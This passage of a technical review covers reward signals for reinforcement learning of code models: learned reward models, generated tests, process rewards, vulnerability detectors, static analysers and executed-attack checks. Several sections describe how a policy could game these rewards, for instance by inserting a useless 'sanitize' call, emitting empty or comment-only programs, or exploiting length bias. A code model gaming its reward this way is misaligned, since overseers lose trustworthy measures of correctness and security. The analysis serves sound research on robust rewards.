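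*Two-stage training for better tests.* Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, train a model first to write correct tests, then to write correct tests that also catch wrong programs. In the first stage, a test earns a reward of 1 if a trusted solution produces its expected output and the test is not copied from the task description. In the second, the test must also make a particular wrong program fail. These wrong programs come from the model's own recent attempts, so the tests target its current mistakes.

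In one task, a program reads the score at several moments of a football match and must print the largest number of draws that could have appeared on the scoreboard. After writing a program that counted some draws twice, the model produced a test with the scores 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3. The correct answer is 4 (0:0, 1:1, 2:2 and 3:3), but the faulty program prints 5 because it counts 2:2 at the end of one interval and again at the start of the next.

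Starting with the second stage worked badly because an untrained model almost never produced a test that met both conditions. Xu and colleagues therefore moved to the second stage only once about 75% of the tests were correct, which took 200 steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 steps for one with 7 billion.

Learning to write tests made the smaller model slightly better at writing programs. On TACO, another collection of contest problems, it solved 12.31% at the first attempt, compared with 11.16% for a model trained for the same number of steps only on writing programs. The difference was much larger when each model sampled 16 programs per problem and used its own tests to choose one, with 20.52% solved compared with 11.92%.

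Throughout training, the dataset's tests determined the reward for programs. The generated tests were used only to reward test writing and, later, to help choose among finished programs, so their value as a reward for code remains untested. The method also needs a trusted solution for every training problem. This requirement and a minimum of 50 tests per problem reduced TACO from 25,433 problems to 6,318.

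### Reward models that predict whether code works

A learned reward model scores a program without running it. Given a task and a program, it returns a number that should be higher for programs that work. To train one, Zhu and colleagues first trained a code model on DeepCoder with ordinary test rewards and kept the programs it wrote during training. They paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same task that failed at least one. They also added programs written for other tasks as negative examples, so that good code for the wrong task would score badly.

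The training uses a pairwise loss. If $r^+$ is the model's score for the passing program and $r^-$ its score for the failing one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability that the first program is the better one. If the passing program scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores, the loss is 0.69, and if the failing program scores 2 points higher, it is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to make the loss smaller, which moves the two scores apart in the right direction.

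The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same task, so adding 5 to all of them leaves it unchanged. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point, and a score of 3 may be good on one task and poor on another. This isn't a problem for GRPO, which compares programs only within a task. But invalid programs need a score below all valid ones, and if they earned 0, a valid program with a raw score of −2 would rank below them. The researchers therefore pass each valid program's score through $\ln(1+e^z)$, which is always positive and turns −2 into 0.13. They give 0 to any answer whose code does not parse or is spread over several blocks.

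Training on DeepCoder with the reward model CodeScaler as the only reward led to a higher average score on four benchmarks than training with the tests CodeScaler had learned from. Two earlier reward models did worse. One was Skywork's, which judges text of all kinds, and the other was AceCodeRM, a code-specific model from the 2025 AceCoder project.

| Reward | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
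|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| All-or-nothing tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Surprisingly, a model trained to predict test results was a better reward than the results themselves, even though it makes mistakes. Given one passing and one failing program, it scored the passing one higher 87.9% of the time, even on the same kind of rollouts it had learned from. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to its finer scale. The reward model still ranks programs that all fail the tests, and some of these may be closer to a solution. However, the reward model took more effort, because building it first required a complete reinforcement learning run with tests.

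The reward model needs tests only during training, so it can later score tasks that have none. Adding 20,000 such tasks raised the smaller model's average from 38.56 to 39.60. With the same enlarged collection, the run that used Skywork's model collapsed, as answers quickly grew longer and their scores fell. The run that used AceCodeRM got steadily worse. A learned reward can therefore fail completely in cases where tests would only give a weak signal.

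The quality of the labels matters too. The researchers trained another reward model on programs from KodCode, whose tests were written by a model, and used it to train a code model on a third collection. That code model scored 2.56 points lower on CodeContests and 4.37 lower on CodeForces than one trained with the original CodeScaler, probably because errors in KodCode's tests caused errors in the reward model.

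It is less clear how strict the labels should be. AceCoder counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. A version of CodeScaler with a 70% threshold averaged 37.94 across four benchmarks, compared with 38.56 for the strict version. Zhu and colleagues conclude that nearly correct programs add noise. But the looser version did better on two of the benchmarks, and its lower average comes mostly from a drop of nearly 5 points on MBPP.

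Scoring programs with a reward model is also faster than testing them. In a comparison on 467 problems with eight programs each, the reward model took 146 seconds. Running the programs on eight generated tests per problem took 517 seconds, and writing those tests took another 979. The reward model is therefore about 3.5 times as fast if good tests already exist, and about 10 times as fast if a model has to write them.

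### Scoring an agent's whole attempt

A coding agent works through a repository in many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands, but a single test result at the end covers all of them. Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM to score such attempts. The model takes the full record of an attempt and predicts "yes" or "no" on whether the agent solved the problem. The score is $P_y/(P_y+P_n)$, a number between 0 and 1, where $P_y$ and $P_n$ are the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". Because the records are long, a reward model limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts, while one with room for 128,000 could score 99.5%.

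The researchers found that a reward model's ability to pick the best of several attempts, which is often used to judge it, is a poor predictor of how it will work in training. Two early versions improved the choice among attempts by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training improved smoothly with the first as the reward, but became unstable and collapsed with the second.

This happens because choosing a program uses only the top score, whereas reinforcement learning uses all of them. For example, two of four attempts might succeed, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, while the two failures score 0.5 each. Picking the highest score gives a successful attempt, but training makes the other successful attempt less likely because its score is the lowest in the group. So the tests of Xu and colleagues might be a poor reward even though they are good at selecting programs.

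Shum and colleagues therefore recommend two further measures. The first is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The second is calibration, or how closely scores match actual success rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed. The model that collapsed in training had an AUC 0.095 lower and a calibration error three times as large. Because it was worse on both measures, the experiment does not show which difference caused the collapse. Increasing the training data from 500 to 100,000 examples reduced the average gap between scores and actual success rates from 0.481 to about a seventh of that.

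For the final training runs, they added SWE-RM's score $s$ to a reward based on tests:

- $1 + s$ if the attempt passes the tests
- $0 + s$ if it finishes and fails
- $-0.5 + s$ if it does not finish

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt cannot score higher than a successful one. The reward model only affects the ranking of attempts with the same test result, except that the scores of failed and unfinished attempts overlap somewhat. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the agent trained with both tests and the reward model solved 54.8%, and the agent trained with tests alone solved 51.8%. That is a difference of 15 problems, but the combination also came first on four other benchmarks, where it scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than tests alone.

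With SWE-RM alone as the reward, the agent improved faster at first and then levelled off at a lower score than with the combination, probably because the reward model's errors mattered more as the agent improved. On the four other benchmarks, it did about as well as with tests alone. Training with a poorly calibrated reward model gave a score of 15.0 on Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, compared with 30.0 for tests alone.

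### Rewards for intermediate steps

All the rewards described so far give one number for a whole program or attempt, and GRPO applies it to every token. A process reward instead scores individual steps, either lines of code or the reasoning the model writes before the code. This is meant to direct the update at the part that caused the result.

*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) describes a method that uses the ordinary test result but limits which tokens it affects. The method runs a failing program alongside a correct reference solution, records the values each computes, and finds the first place where the two differ in meaning. It then applies the advantage only to the tokens responsible and leaves later tokens out of the update. If a program reads its input correctly and then makes an error in a loop, the input code is no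 longer penalised. This raised accuracy over GRPO by 3.1 points on HumanEval, to 82.1%, and by 1.5 points on MBPP, while training took 18% longer. The method works only for failing programs that use broadly the same approach as the reference, because different algorithms compute different values even when both are right.

*BoT-GRPO* (2026) penalises individual lines in programs for web pages. The penalties come from the compiler, the code checker ESLint and a language model that reviews the code, and they decrease with distance from the faulty line. The method needs no reference solution, but a compiler often reports an error some distance from its cause.

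Scoring the model's reasoning is riskier, because a persuasive explanation can precede a program that does not work. If the reward pays for good reasoning in every case, the model can raise its score by writing better explanations while its programs keep failing. For this reason, *ReCode* (2025) pays the process reward only if the program passes:

$$\mathbb{I}(R_{\text{out}} = 1)\cdot R_{\text{proc}}$$

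Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the test result and $R_{\text{proc}}$ is a reward model's score, between 0 and 1, for the reasoning. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Scoring the reasoning also provides a training signal on tasks that have become too easy. If all four programs in a group pass and their reasoning scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 instead of zero. But training now makes the last program less likely, even though it works. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 would give exactly the same advantages, so even trivial differences between correct programs can produce a full-sized update. The reward model for reasoning therefore has to be reliable in these groups, where the tests can't correct its errors.

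When every program in a group fails, the condition means none of them receives the process reward, and the model learns nothing from the group. Shum and colleagues add the reward model's score to failed attempts too. Their agent can therefore learn from tasks it has never solved, but the risk is that the update in those groups depends entirely on how the reward model scores the failed attempts.

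## Training a vulnerability detector to give the security reward

A reward model for correctness can learn from programs that have passed or failed tests. For security, the closest equivalent is the code in vulnerability-detection datasets, which is labeled because a developer found and fixed the flaw. Wu and colleagues trained SecCoderX's 8-billion-parameter detector on such data. The policy's program earns the security reward only if the detector classifies it as "Not Vulnerable".

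### From labelled code to a reasoned verdict

A label gives the right answer without the reason for it. Wu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4.1, write the reasons, and then trained the detector in two rounds:

1. They collected 37,000 labelled samples covering 144 CWE types and nine programming languages. These came from PrimeVul and a second dataset, which they name as CrossVul in one place and DiverseVul in another.
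2. GPT-4.1 analysed each sample in three stages. It summarised what the code does (understand), listed the weaknesses that such code might have and the functions where they could occur (speculate), and inspected those functions one by one (analyse).
3. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model that can already reason at length, to reproduce these analyses and verdicts.
4. They continued with GRPO on R2Vul, which covers 265 CWE types. The detector wrote ten analyses of each sample, and each analysis earned 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 if it did not.

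For the first version of `find_user`, the detector would first write, in its understanding stage, that the function looks up a user by name. In the speculation stage, it would list SQL injection, because the name comes from outside and ends up in a query. In the analysis, it would trace `name` into the string and find that nothing separates it from the command. The detector writes its verdict last, so the verdict can draw on all three stages.

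GPT-4.1 received the correct label and CWE type, with instructions not to use them in its analysis. A model given the answer may still write an argument that leads to it, even if the argument is unsound. The GRPO round cannot correct unsound reasoning because it rewards only the verdict.

In one example that Wu and colleagues present as a success, the detector reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The code, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, reads a batch number from its input and stores a count at that position. The detector correctly classified it as vulnerable to CWE-787, writing outside the bounds of a block of memory. Its stated reason was that the write happens before the code checks the batch number, but in the printed code the check comes first. That check only rules out numbers that are too large, so a negative number is a more likely cause. This faulty analysis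 would still earn the full GRPO reward of 1.

### Naming the weakness in advance

Without a hint, a detector has to search for hundreds of CWE types, because a program can be free of injection flaws and still leak memory or write a password to a log. If the hint is CWE-89 (SQL injection), the detector can find every place where the program builds a database query and check whether outside text gets into the command.

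SecCoderX can supply this hint without extra labelling because its tasks already carry CWE labels. However, a policy trained with the hint could learn to avoid the named weakness and introduce another. The detector's instructions partly guard against this by telling it to look for any other vulnerabilities too, but it gives only one verdict for all of them. A "Vulnerable" verdict may therefore concern a weakness unrelated to the task.

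### What the scores mean for a reward

Wu and colleagues tested the detector on four benchmarks: the PrimeVul and R2Vul test sets; SVEN, a smaller collection of security fixes; and ProSec, which consists of code written by language models. Precision averaged 59.37%, so about six in ten "Vulnerable" verdicts were right. Recall, the share of vulnerable programs that the detector caught, averaged 81.20%. F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, averaged 67.90. This was the highest of all the models they tested, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 at 66.34.

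However, a program that always answers "Vulnerable" does almost as well. If half the test programs are vulnerable, its precision is 50% and its recall 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. Wu and colleagues give only the sizes of the benchmarks, but the share of vulnerable programs can be worked out from the recalls. On PrimeVul, every model's recall is a multiple of 1/435, which implies that 435 of the 870 test functions are vulnerable. The same arithmetic gives an even split on SVEN and ProSec, and 906 vulnerable programs to 932 secure ones on R2Vul. On PrimeVul, the detector's F1 of 61.96 is below the 66.7 that always answering "Vulnerable" would get.

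F1 says little about how the detector treats secure code, which matters for a reward. The missing number is the false-alarm rate $f$, the share of secure programs that the detector calls vulnerable. With $V$ vulnerable and $S$ secure programs, the detector catches $RV$ of the vulnerable ones. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, so the number of false alarms is $RV(1-P)/P$, and

$$f = \frac{V}{S}\cdot\frac{R(1-P)}{P}$$

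On a balanced set, $V/S$ is 1, so the precision and recall averaged across the benchmarks give a false positive rate of $0.812 \times 0.4063/0.5937$, or about 56%. Calculating the rate for each benchmark and then averaging is more accurate and gives 59%.

| Benchmark | F1 | False alarms | Secure code rewarded | Vulnerable code rewarded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 61.96 | 80% | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
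| SVEN | 68.55 | 61% | 39% | 16% | 23 points |
| ProSec | 69.28 | 68% | 32% | 11% | 21 points |
| R2Vul | 71.80 | 26% | 74% | 29% | 45 points |
| Average | 67.90 | 59% | 41% | 19% | 22 points |

The gap in the last column is the difference between how often secure and vulnerable code gets the reward. On PrimeVul, the detector would reward 88 of the 435 secure functions and 84 of the 435 vulnerable ones, so the reward would barely distinguish secure code from vulnerable code.

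PrimeVul may be an unusually hard test. Half of its functions appear to be vulnerable and the other half to be the same functions after a fix, often with only a line or two changed. The programs in a GRPO group can differ much more. Much larger models also have trouble judging whether source code is vulnerable. Le and colleagues measured 61.16% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a different set of programs. The SecCoderX detector's average recall and false-alarm rate imply an accuracy of about 61% on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%.

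### What each round of training changed

The gap also changes how we should interpret the ablations, in which Wu and colleagues left out parts of the training. The false-alarm rates and gaps below are calculated from their precision and recall on each benchmark.

| Version of the detector | F1 | Recall | False alarms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 57.71 | 55.65% | 34% | 22 points |
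| Fine-tuned on verdicts without reasoning | 53.75 | 49.27% | 31% | 18 points |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's reasoning | 62.61 | 62.92% | 37% | 26 points |
| The same, followed by GRPO (full version) | 67.90 | 81.20% | 59% | 22 points |

Training on the reasoning improved the detector by both measures, while training on bare verdicts made it worse. GRPO's results are less encouraging. It raised F1 by 5.3 points, which Wu and colleagues interpret as better generalisation to unseen code. But the gap between recall and false alarms shrank, because false alarms rose more than recall. The gap grew only on R2Vul, the dataset used for the GRPO round, where it went from 31 to 45 points. It fell from 33 to 23 on SVEN, from 32 to 21 on ProSec and from 8 to 1 on PrimeVul.

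The detector therefore seems to have learned to judge code like that in the R2Vul dataset and become more likely to answer "Vulnerable" on other code. An earlier 7-billion-parameter detector, also called R2Vul and trained on the same data, shows a similar pattern. Its gap was 55 points on its own test set, 4 on SVEN and 6 on ProSec, and it was slightly worse than chance on PrimeVul. Even so, its average F1 was 66.68.

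The gap may have fallen partly because the detector's threshold shifted. A detector that flags code on weaker evidence can show a smaller gap even if it has learned just as much about security. A reward based on the probability of the verdict, instead of a yes or no, would preserve more of what the detector has learned.

Removing the CWE hint lowered the average F1 from 67.90 to 63.98, but the lower figure is doubtful because the precision, recall and F1 listed for R2Vul without the hint are identical to those for SVEN, which looks like a copying error. On the three other benchmarks, the hint raised the average F1 from 63.4 to 66.6 and the gap from 8 to 15 points. The hint therefore appears to help, and by more than the change in F1 suggests.

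### Random and systematic errors

A reward can contain many errors and still train a model in the right direction. Suppose the detector's mistakes are random, so that nothing in a program's text makes a mistake more likely. If a "Not Vulnerable" verdict earns 1, a secure program earns $1-f$ on average and a vulnerable one earns $1-R$. The difference is

$$(1-f)-(1-R) = R-f$$

which is the gap. As long as it is positive, secure programs earn more on average, and the errors only weaken the signal. With the average rates, a secure program gets a higher reward than a vulnerable one about a third of the time and a lower one about one time in nine. The other pairs are ties. In a large group with equal numbers of both, secure programs would get an average advantage of about +0.24, compared with +1 from a perfect detector. Training then needs more rollouts to achieve the same effect. A weak signal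 can be enough, however. When Wu and colleagues removed the security reward from SecCoderX, the policy's share of secure programs was about 6 points lower.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because the policy can learn to cause them. Suppose a detector catches 98% of the vulnerable programs in a benchmark, and the 2% it misses all pass their input through a function called `sanitize`, which only removes spaces. If one of ten vulnerable versions of `find_user` contains that call, it alone earns the reward and gets an advantage of +3. The same happens whenever the call appears, so the policy soon writes it into most programs. The detector would still catch 98% of the vulnerable programs in the benchmark, but hardly any of those the policy now writes. If the misses were random, each one would reinforce a different program, and the effects would largely cancel out.

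False alarms can also be systematic. A detector that flags every database query gives the reward only to programs without one, such as the version of `find_user` that returns an empty list. Le and colleagues warn that false alarms push a policy towards over-defensive code that does less of what it is supposed to do. In their system, a program loses the security reward only if running it produces direct evidence of a successful attack.

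A detector can learn such errors from its training data. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) found in *SecCodePRM* that the vulnerable examples in BigVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ functions, average 720 tokens and the secure ones 256. In an unpaired version of PrimeVul, the averages are 1,508 and 342. A detector trained on these examples could score well by treating long code as vulnerable, and a policy trained against that detector would get a higher reward for writing shorter code. Yu and colleagues left both sets out of their training data. Pairing each vulnerable function with its repaired version removes most of the difference in length.

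Wu and colleagues did not examine which secure programs set off false alarms in SecCoderX. The false-alarm rate ranges from 26% on R2Vul to 80% on PrimeVul. Because it depends so strongly on the kind of code, the errors seem at least partly systematic. A policy could then set off fewer false alarms by writing a different kind of code that is no more secure.

### From human code to the policy's own programs

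Most detection data comes from functions that people wrote inside large projects. The policy's programs are complete answers to short requests, and they differ in naming, comments and error handling. A detector that relies on features of human code may therefore do worse on them. Of the four benchmarks, ProSec is the closest to what the policy writes, and the detector's false-alarm rate there is 68%. The choice of languages may also matter, since SecCoderX draws Python for a fifth of its tasks but the R2Vul data used in the GRPO round contains none.

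Even a benchmark of the policy's own programs would go out of date during training, because the update favours programs that the detector classifies as safe. The share of vulnerable programs would also change, which affects precision. If only one program in ten were vulnerable, a detector with a recall of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 59% would have a precision of about 13%. The gap between recall and the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on that share, so it is the better number to track. Measuring it properly would require sampling programs from the policy at several points in training and labelling them by expert review or by running attacks against them.

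A judge's verdicts can diverge from actual security even without training. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its programs over five rounds in response to a language model's judgments of the source code. The share of programs judged secure rose by 16 points, but the share that passed hidden tests for both function and security did not rise.

### Scoring parts of a program

SecCoderX gives one verdict for a whole program. Yu and colleagues instead built their detector, SecCodePRM, as a process reward model, which scores each block of code as the code model writes it. They argue that this suits security because experts can often recognise a flaw after reading 40% to 60% of the code.

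They split each function at its blank lines and merge fragments that belong together. To label the blocks, they compare a vulnerable function with its repaired version. Blocks that the fix changed count as vulnerable, and so do functions that call the flawed one. All other blocks, including everything in the repaired version, count as secure. A fix that inserts a missing check usually changes the block around it, so even an omission can be assigned to a block. They then train a 7-billion-parameter code model to predict each block's label from the code up to that point. The score $r_t$ for block $t$ is the model's probability of "secure" minus its probability of "vulnerable", so it lies between −1 and 1.

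One bad block can make a whole program unsafe, so the overall detection score is a weighted average that favours low scores:

$$R = \sum_t w_t r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{-r_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $R$ is the program's score, and a smaller $\tau$ gives the worst blocks more weight. Three blocks with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6 have an ordinary average of 0.37, but with $\tau = 1$ the weighted average is −0.14. In a test of choosing among ten candidate programs, 85% of the first choices were secure when the lowest block score was used, compared with 62% when a weighted average favoured the safest blocks.

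SecCodePRM's detection results vary widely between datasets. On PrimeVul, it classified both the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code correctly in 93.66% of pairs, with no false alarms, compared with 12.94% of pairs for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. On SVEN, restricted to four CWE types, SecCodePRM's accuracy was 72%, still 12 points above the best earlier detector. The difference suggests that it learned features particular to PrimeVul, which also supplied training data. Its scores for individual blocks are less reliable. On SVEN, 45% of the blocks it flagged were vulnerable, and it found 56% of the vulnerable blocks. Its block-level accuracy was 93%, mainly because most blocks are secure.

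SecCodePRM is useful for choosing among finished programs. On CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security, Yu and colleagues took 20 candidates per task from a 7-billion-parameter model. Choosing by the model's own probabilities gave a correct and secure program on 32.65% of the tasks, and choosing with SecCodePRM raised this to 42.86%. A scorer that selects programs well may still train a model poorly, as Shum and colleagues showed with coding agents. Le and colleagues later trained policies on SecCodePRM's scores, and these did worse on hidden tests than policies trained on their own reward, which is based on executed attacks.

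*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual tokens. Its method, SRCode, first fine-tunes a model to detect and repair vulnerabilities, then trains it with PPO to write secure C and C++ code. During PPO, a much larger teacher model with 480 billion parameters reads each program and lists the tokens that make it secure, such as those in a bounds check. Each of these tokens gets a reward of 0.2. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, the program also gets a penalty of up to 0.2, divided equally among all its tokens. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty because many vulnerabilities come from missing code and can't be traced to particular tokens. A separate reward model also scores the program.

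These amounts could allow reward hacking. Suppose a vulnerable program has 200 tokens and the teacher credits ten of them. The credits add up to 2.0, while the penalty is at most 0.2, or 0.001 per token. PPO's value function will learn to predict the reward from the usual number of credits, but a program with more checks than usual still gets more than predicted, even if the extra checks are useless. The teacher also returns a list of words without their positions, so a common word such as `if` may earn credit wherever it occurs.

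The published results show no sign of such a failure. After SRCode training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote correct and secure programs for 38.5% of CWEval's C and C++ tasks, up from 28.9%, and its general coding scores did not fall. The same training without the token rewards reached only 30.8%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, so the token rewards would account for about four of them. On CyberSecEval, a larger benchmark that checks only security, the token rewards raised the pass rate from 66.8% to 74.8%.

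It is unclear whether the gain comes from scoring individual tokens. Removing the token rewards also removed the 480-billion-parameter teacher's judgement, so the weaker run had less information about security as well as less precise feedback. A run with one score from the same teacher for each whole program would separate the two explanations. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the teacher's knowledge of security, but do not report how often the teacher's verdicts are wrong.

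## Static analysers and executed attacks as security rewards

SecCoderX's detector needed training on labelled examples to recognise vulnerabilities. Static analysers and executed attacks can provide a security reward without such training.

### What a static analyser can detect

The simplest analysers look for risky constructs one at a time. Bandit, an open-source tool for Python, warns about `eval` (which runs text as code), unsafe ways of starting other programs, and weak cryptography. More thorough analysers follow data through the program. They mark the places where outside text enters, called sources, and the operations where it could do damage, called sinks. They then report any route from a source to a sink that lacks a safeguard along the way.

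In the first version of `find_user`, the parameter `name` is a source and the call to `db.execute` is a sink. The analyser follows `name` into the string `query` and `query` into the call, and reports an SQL injection. When the program sends the name separately, no outside text gets into the query string, so the analyser reports nothing. The empty function has no sink, so it also gets a clean result.

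A static analyser needs no training data and returns the same result every time it checks the same program. It covers branches that no test reaches, and it reports findings at specific lines that a person can check.

A static analyser's weaknesses come from its rules. Because it doesn't run the program, it can't reliably determine whether a home-made filter removes every dangerous character. It also has no description of the task, so it may not flag a function that shows one customer's invoices to another. Le and colleagues warn that a superficial rewrite can remove a warning without removing the vulnerability. For example, a policy could exploit a rule that accepts any call to `sanitize` as a safeguard, just as it could exploit a learned detector that relies on the function's name.

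### The case against analysers in training

Wu and colleagues decided against static analysers for SecCoderX for three reasons:

- **Coverage.** Each tool has rules for a fixed set of CWE types and languages, and misses vulnerabilities outside it.
- **Speed.** CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, often has to run several rules on each program, and a single training step can produce thousands of programs.
- **Compilation.** Many tools need code that compiles, especially in C and C++, but a coding task often asks for only one function.

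SecCoderX supports the first two points with a comparison on four vulnerability-detection benchmarks, in which the analysers were slower than its learned detector and had lower F1 scores. However, F1 favors tools that raise many alarms. On a balanced benchmark, an analyser that flags 30% of the vulnerable programs and 2% of the secure ones has an F1 of only 45. The gap between those two rates is 28 points, compared with an average of 22 for SecCoderX's detector, so such an analyser could still be the better reward.

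The speed and compilation problems mainly affect large general-purpose tools. A small analyser for short Python programs avoids most of them, but it still needs a rule for code it can't process. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) computes its Pylint score only for programs that parse, because Pylint is unreliable on malformed code. Even among programs that parse, the shortest are the easiest to keep free of warnings. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023), which describes an early system that penalised errors found by a compiler, warned that a model could avoid these errors by ending the program immediately.

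### REAL: program analysis and unit tests

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their own detectors after finding CodeQL ineffective on their benchmark. Their system, REAL, covers 18 CWE types, including SQL injection, command injection and path traversal, in which a file name leads outside the permitted folder.

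To check for SQL injection, the detector first rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once. If a program puts a visitor's text in `query` and later replaces it with a constant, the two values go into separate variables, and the detector can follow the one that reaches the database. But it doesn't distinguish between calls to the same function, so if one call passes a constant to a helper and another passes a visitor's text, the harmless call can also cause a warning.

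Yao and colleagues accept such false alarms to miss fewer vulnerabilities. They argue that this steers the model towards code that is easier to reason about. This is reasonable for SQL injection, because sending the values separately from the SQL query is both secure and the easiest way to pass the detector. But a false alarm may penalise good code when the weakness has no such standard fix.

A program earns 1 for security if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. Its functional score is the share of unit tests it passes, and the reward is the average of the two. A program that cannot run gets −1. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using PPO, on three sets of tasks:

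| Dataset | Training tasks | Test tasks | Second score, beside unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 655 | 164 | Detectors for 17 CWE types |
| SafeSQL | 339 | 85 | SQL injection detector |
| APPS+ | 2,038 | 519 | MyPy, a type checker for Python |

APPS+ concerns maintainability instead of security. MyPy reports missing type annotations, for instance, or code that divides a text value by a number.

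The next table shows the percentage of test tasks on which the 7-billion-parameter model's program passed all the unit tests ("works"), passed the detector ("clean"), or did both.

| Training | SecCodePLT+ works | Clean | Both | SafeSQL works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.88 | 39.02 | 10.98 | 64.71 | 88.24 | 58.82 |
| Fine-tuning on secure solutions | 86.59 | 51.22 | 46.34 | 81.18 | 89.41 | 72.94 |
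| Unit tests only | 78.05 | 34.76 | 28.66 | 87.06 | 5.88 | 3.53 |
| Detector only | 34.15 | 83.54 | 28.66 | 63.53 | 100.00 | 63.53 |
| Both (REAL) | 75.61 | 82.93 | 61.59 | 85.88 | 100.00 | 85.88 |

Rewarding programs only for passing the tests made the SafeSQL programs much less secure. The share that passed the detector fell from 88% to 6%, while the share that worked rose by 22 percentage points. As with `find_user`, programs could pass the tests even if they built queries from strings.

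Using the detector as the only reward harmed the smallest model most. On APPS+, MyPy reported no errors in 99.81% of its programs after training, but the share that worked fell from 19.65% to 4.43%. In an earlier experiment on another dataset, the model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. The 7-billion-parameter model lost little or no functionality with the same reward, so the damage depends on the model and the tasks.

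REAL had the highest combined score in all but one comparison with other training methods. The exception was the 0.5-billion-parameter model on SecCodePLT+, where fine-tuning on secure solutions scored 45.73% and REAL scored 39.63%. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model this small is a weak starting point for reinforcement learning.

The security figures have a serious weakness, because the detector that gives the reward also determines which test programs count as clean. If the policy learns to exploit a mistake in the detector, the measured security goes up. Le and colleagues later trained policies with REAL's analyser, and these policies did worse on hidden tests than policies trained on executed attacks.

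A comparison between the detector and security tests, which run each program on attack inputs prepared for its task, has the same problem, because grading with the detector favors the policy trained on it. With the 7-billion-parameter model on SecCodePLT+, training on the detector gave a combined score of 61.59%, compared with 31.71% for training on the security tests. But the policy trained on the detector also passed the functional tests, which don't use the detector, on 75.61% of tasks, compared with 63.41% for the other policy.

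### When the analyser finds nothing

Even an accurate analyser is useless as a reward if it finds nothing to penalise. SecureCodeRL, a pilot study by Sijwali and Saha, took its security score from Bandit, which reported no issues in any of the evaluated programs.

A security reward of 0.4 for every program gives the model nothing to learn from. GRPO would cancel the constant by subtracting the group's mean, and in PPO, which Sijwali and Saha used, the value function learns to predict it. They kept the term to discourage any insecure shortcuts that appeared during training, but their evaluation gives no evidence that it had this effect. Contest programs mostly read numbers and print an answer, which leaves little room for the weaknesses Bandit detects.

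Their earlier benchmark of three untrained models shows another problem with counting findings. StarCoder2 had the highest share of clean programs, 99.7%, but only 20.2% of its programs were valid Python, so at least 79.5% were both clean and invalid. DeepSeek's model wrote valid code far more often but had the lowest share of clean programs, 96.3%. Ranking the models by this security score would reverse their order by programming ability.

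### How FALCON checks a program

Le and colleagues designed FALCON to base its verdicts on what a program does when attacked. It uses a language model to invent the attacks, but separates that job from judging their results:

1. **Choose targets.** The software selects the functions, methods and classes that the coding model has changed, leaving out test files.
2. **Write probes.** The attacker, a language model, writes short scripts that call a target with hostile input or in a hostile environment. A probe records what happens but doesn't state what should happen.
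3. **Reject misleading probes.** Nine rules check each script before it runs, and three more check the record of its execution.
4. **Run the probes.** Each one runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that intercepts network traffic and attempts to start other programs. The resulting record, called a trace, includes inputs, return values, errors, side effects and the functions involved.
5. **Reach a verdict.** The verifier looks for a crash, then applies 21 detectors to the trace. A language model can judge whatever remains unresolved.

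For `find_user`, a probe could create a database with several users and search for the name `' OR '1'='1`. It would record the query that reaches the database and the rows returned. The SQL injection detector reports a violation if the hostile text appears in the query itself and not in a separate parameter. The attacker doesn't have to work out which rows a correct program would return, which removes one source of wrong tests.

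Probes can also place a canary, a distinctive piece of text that shows where data has gone. In the SecCoderX task about creating a folder inside a workspace, a probe could make `build` a link to a folder outside the workspace and request `build/output`. If the program then writes its log file outside the workspace, the violation is visible.

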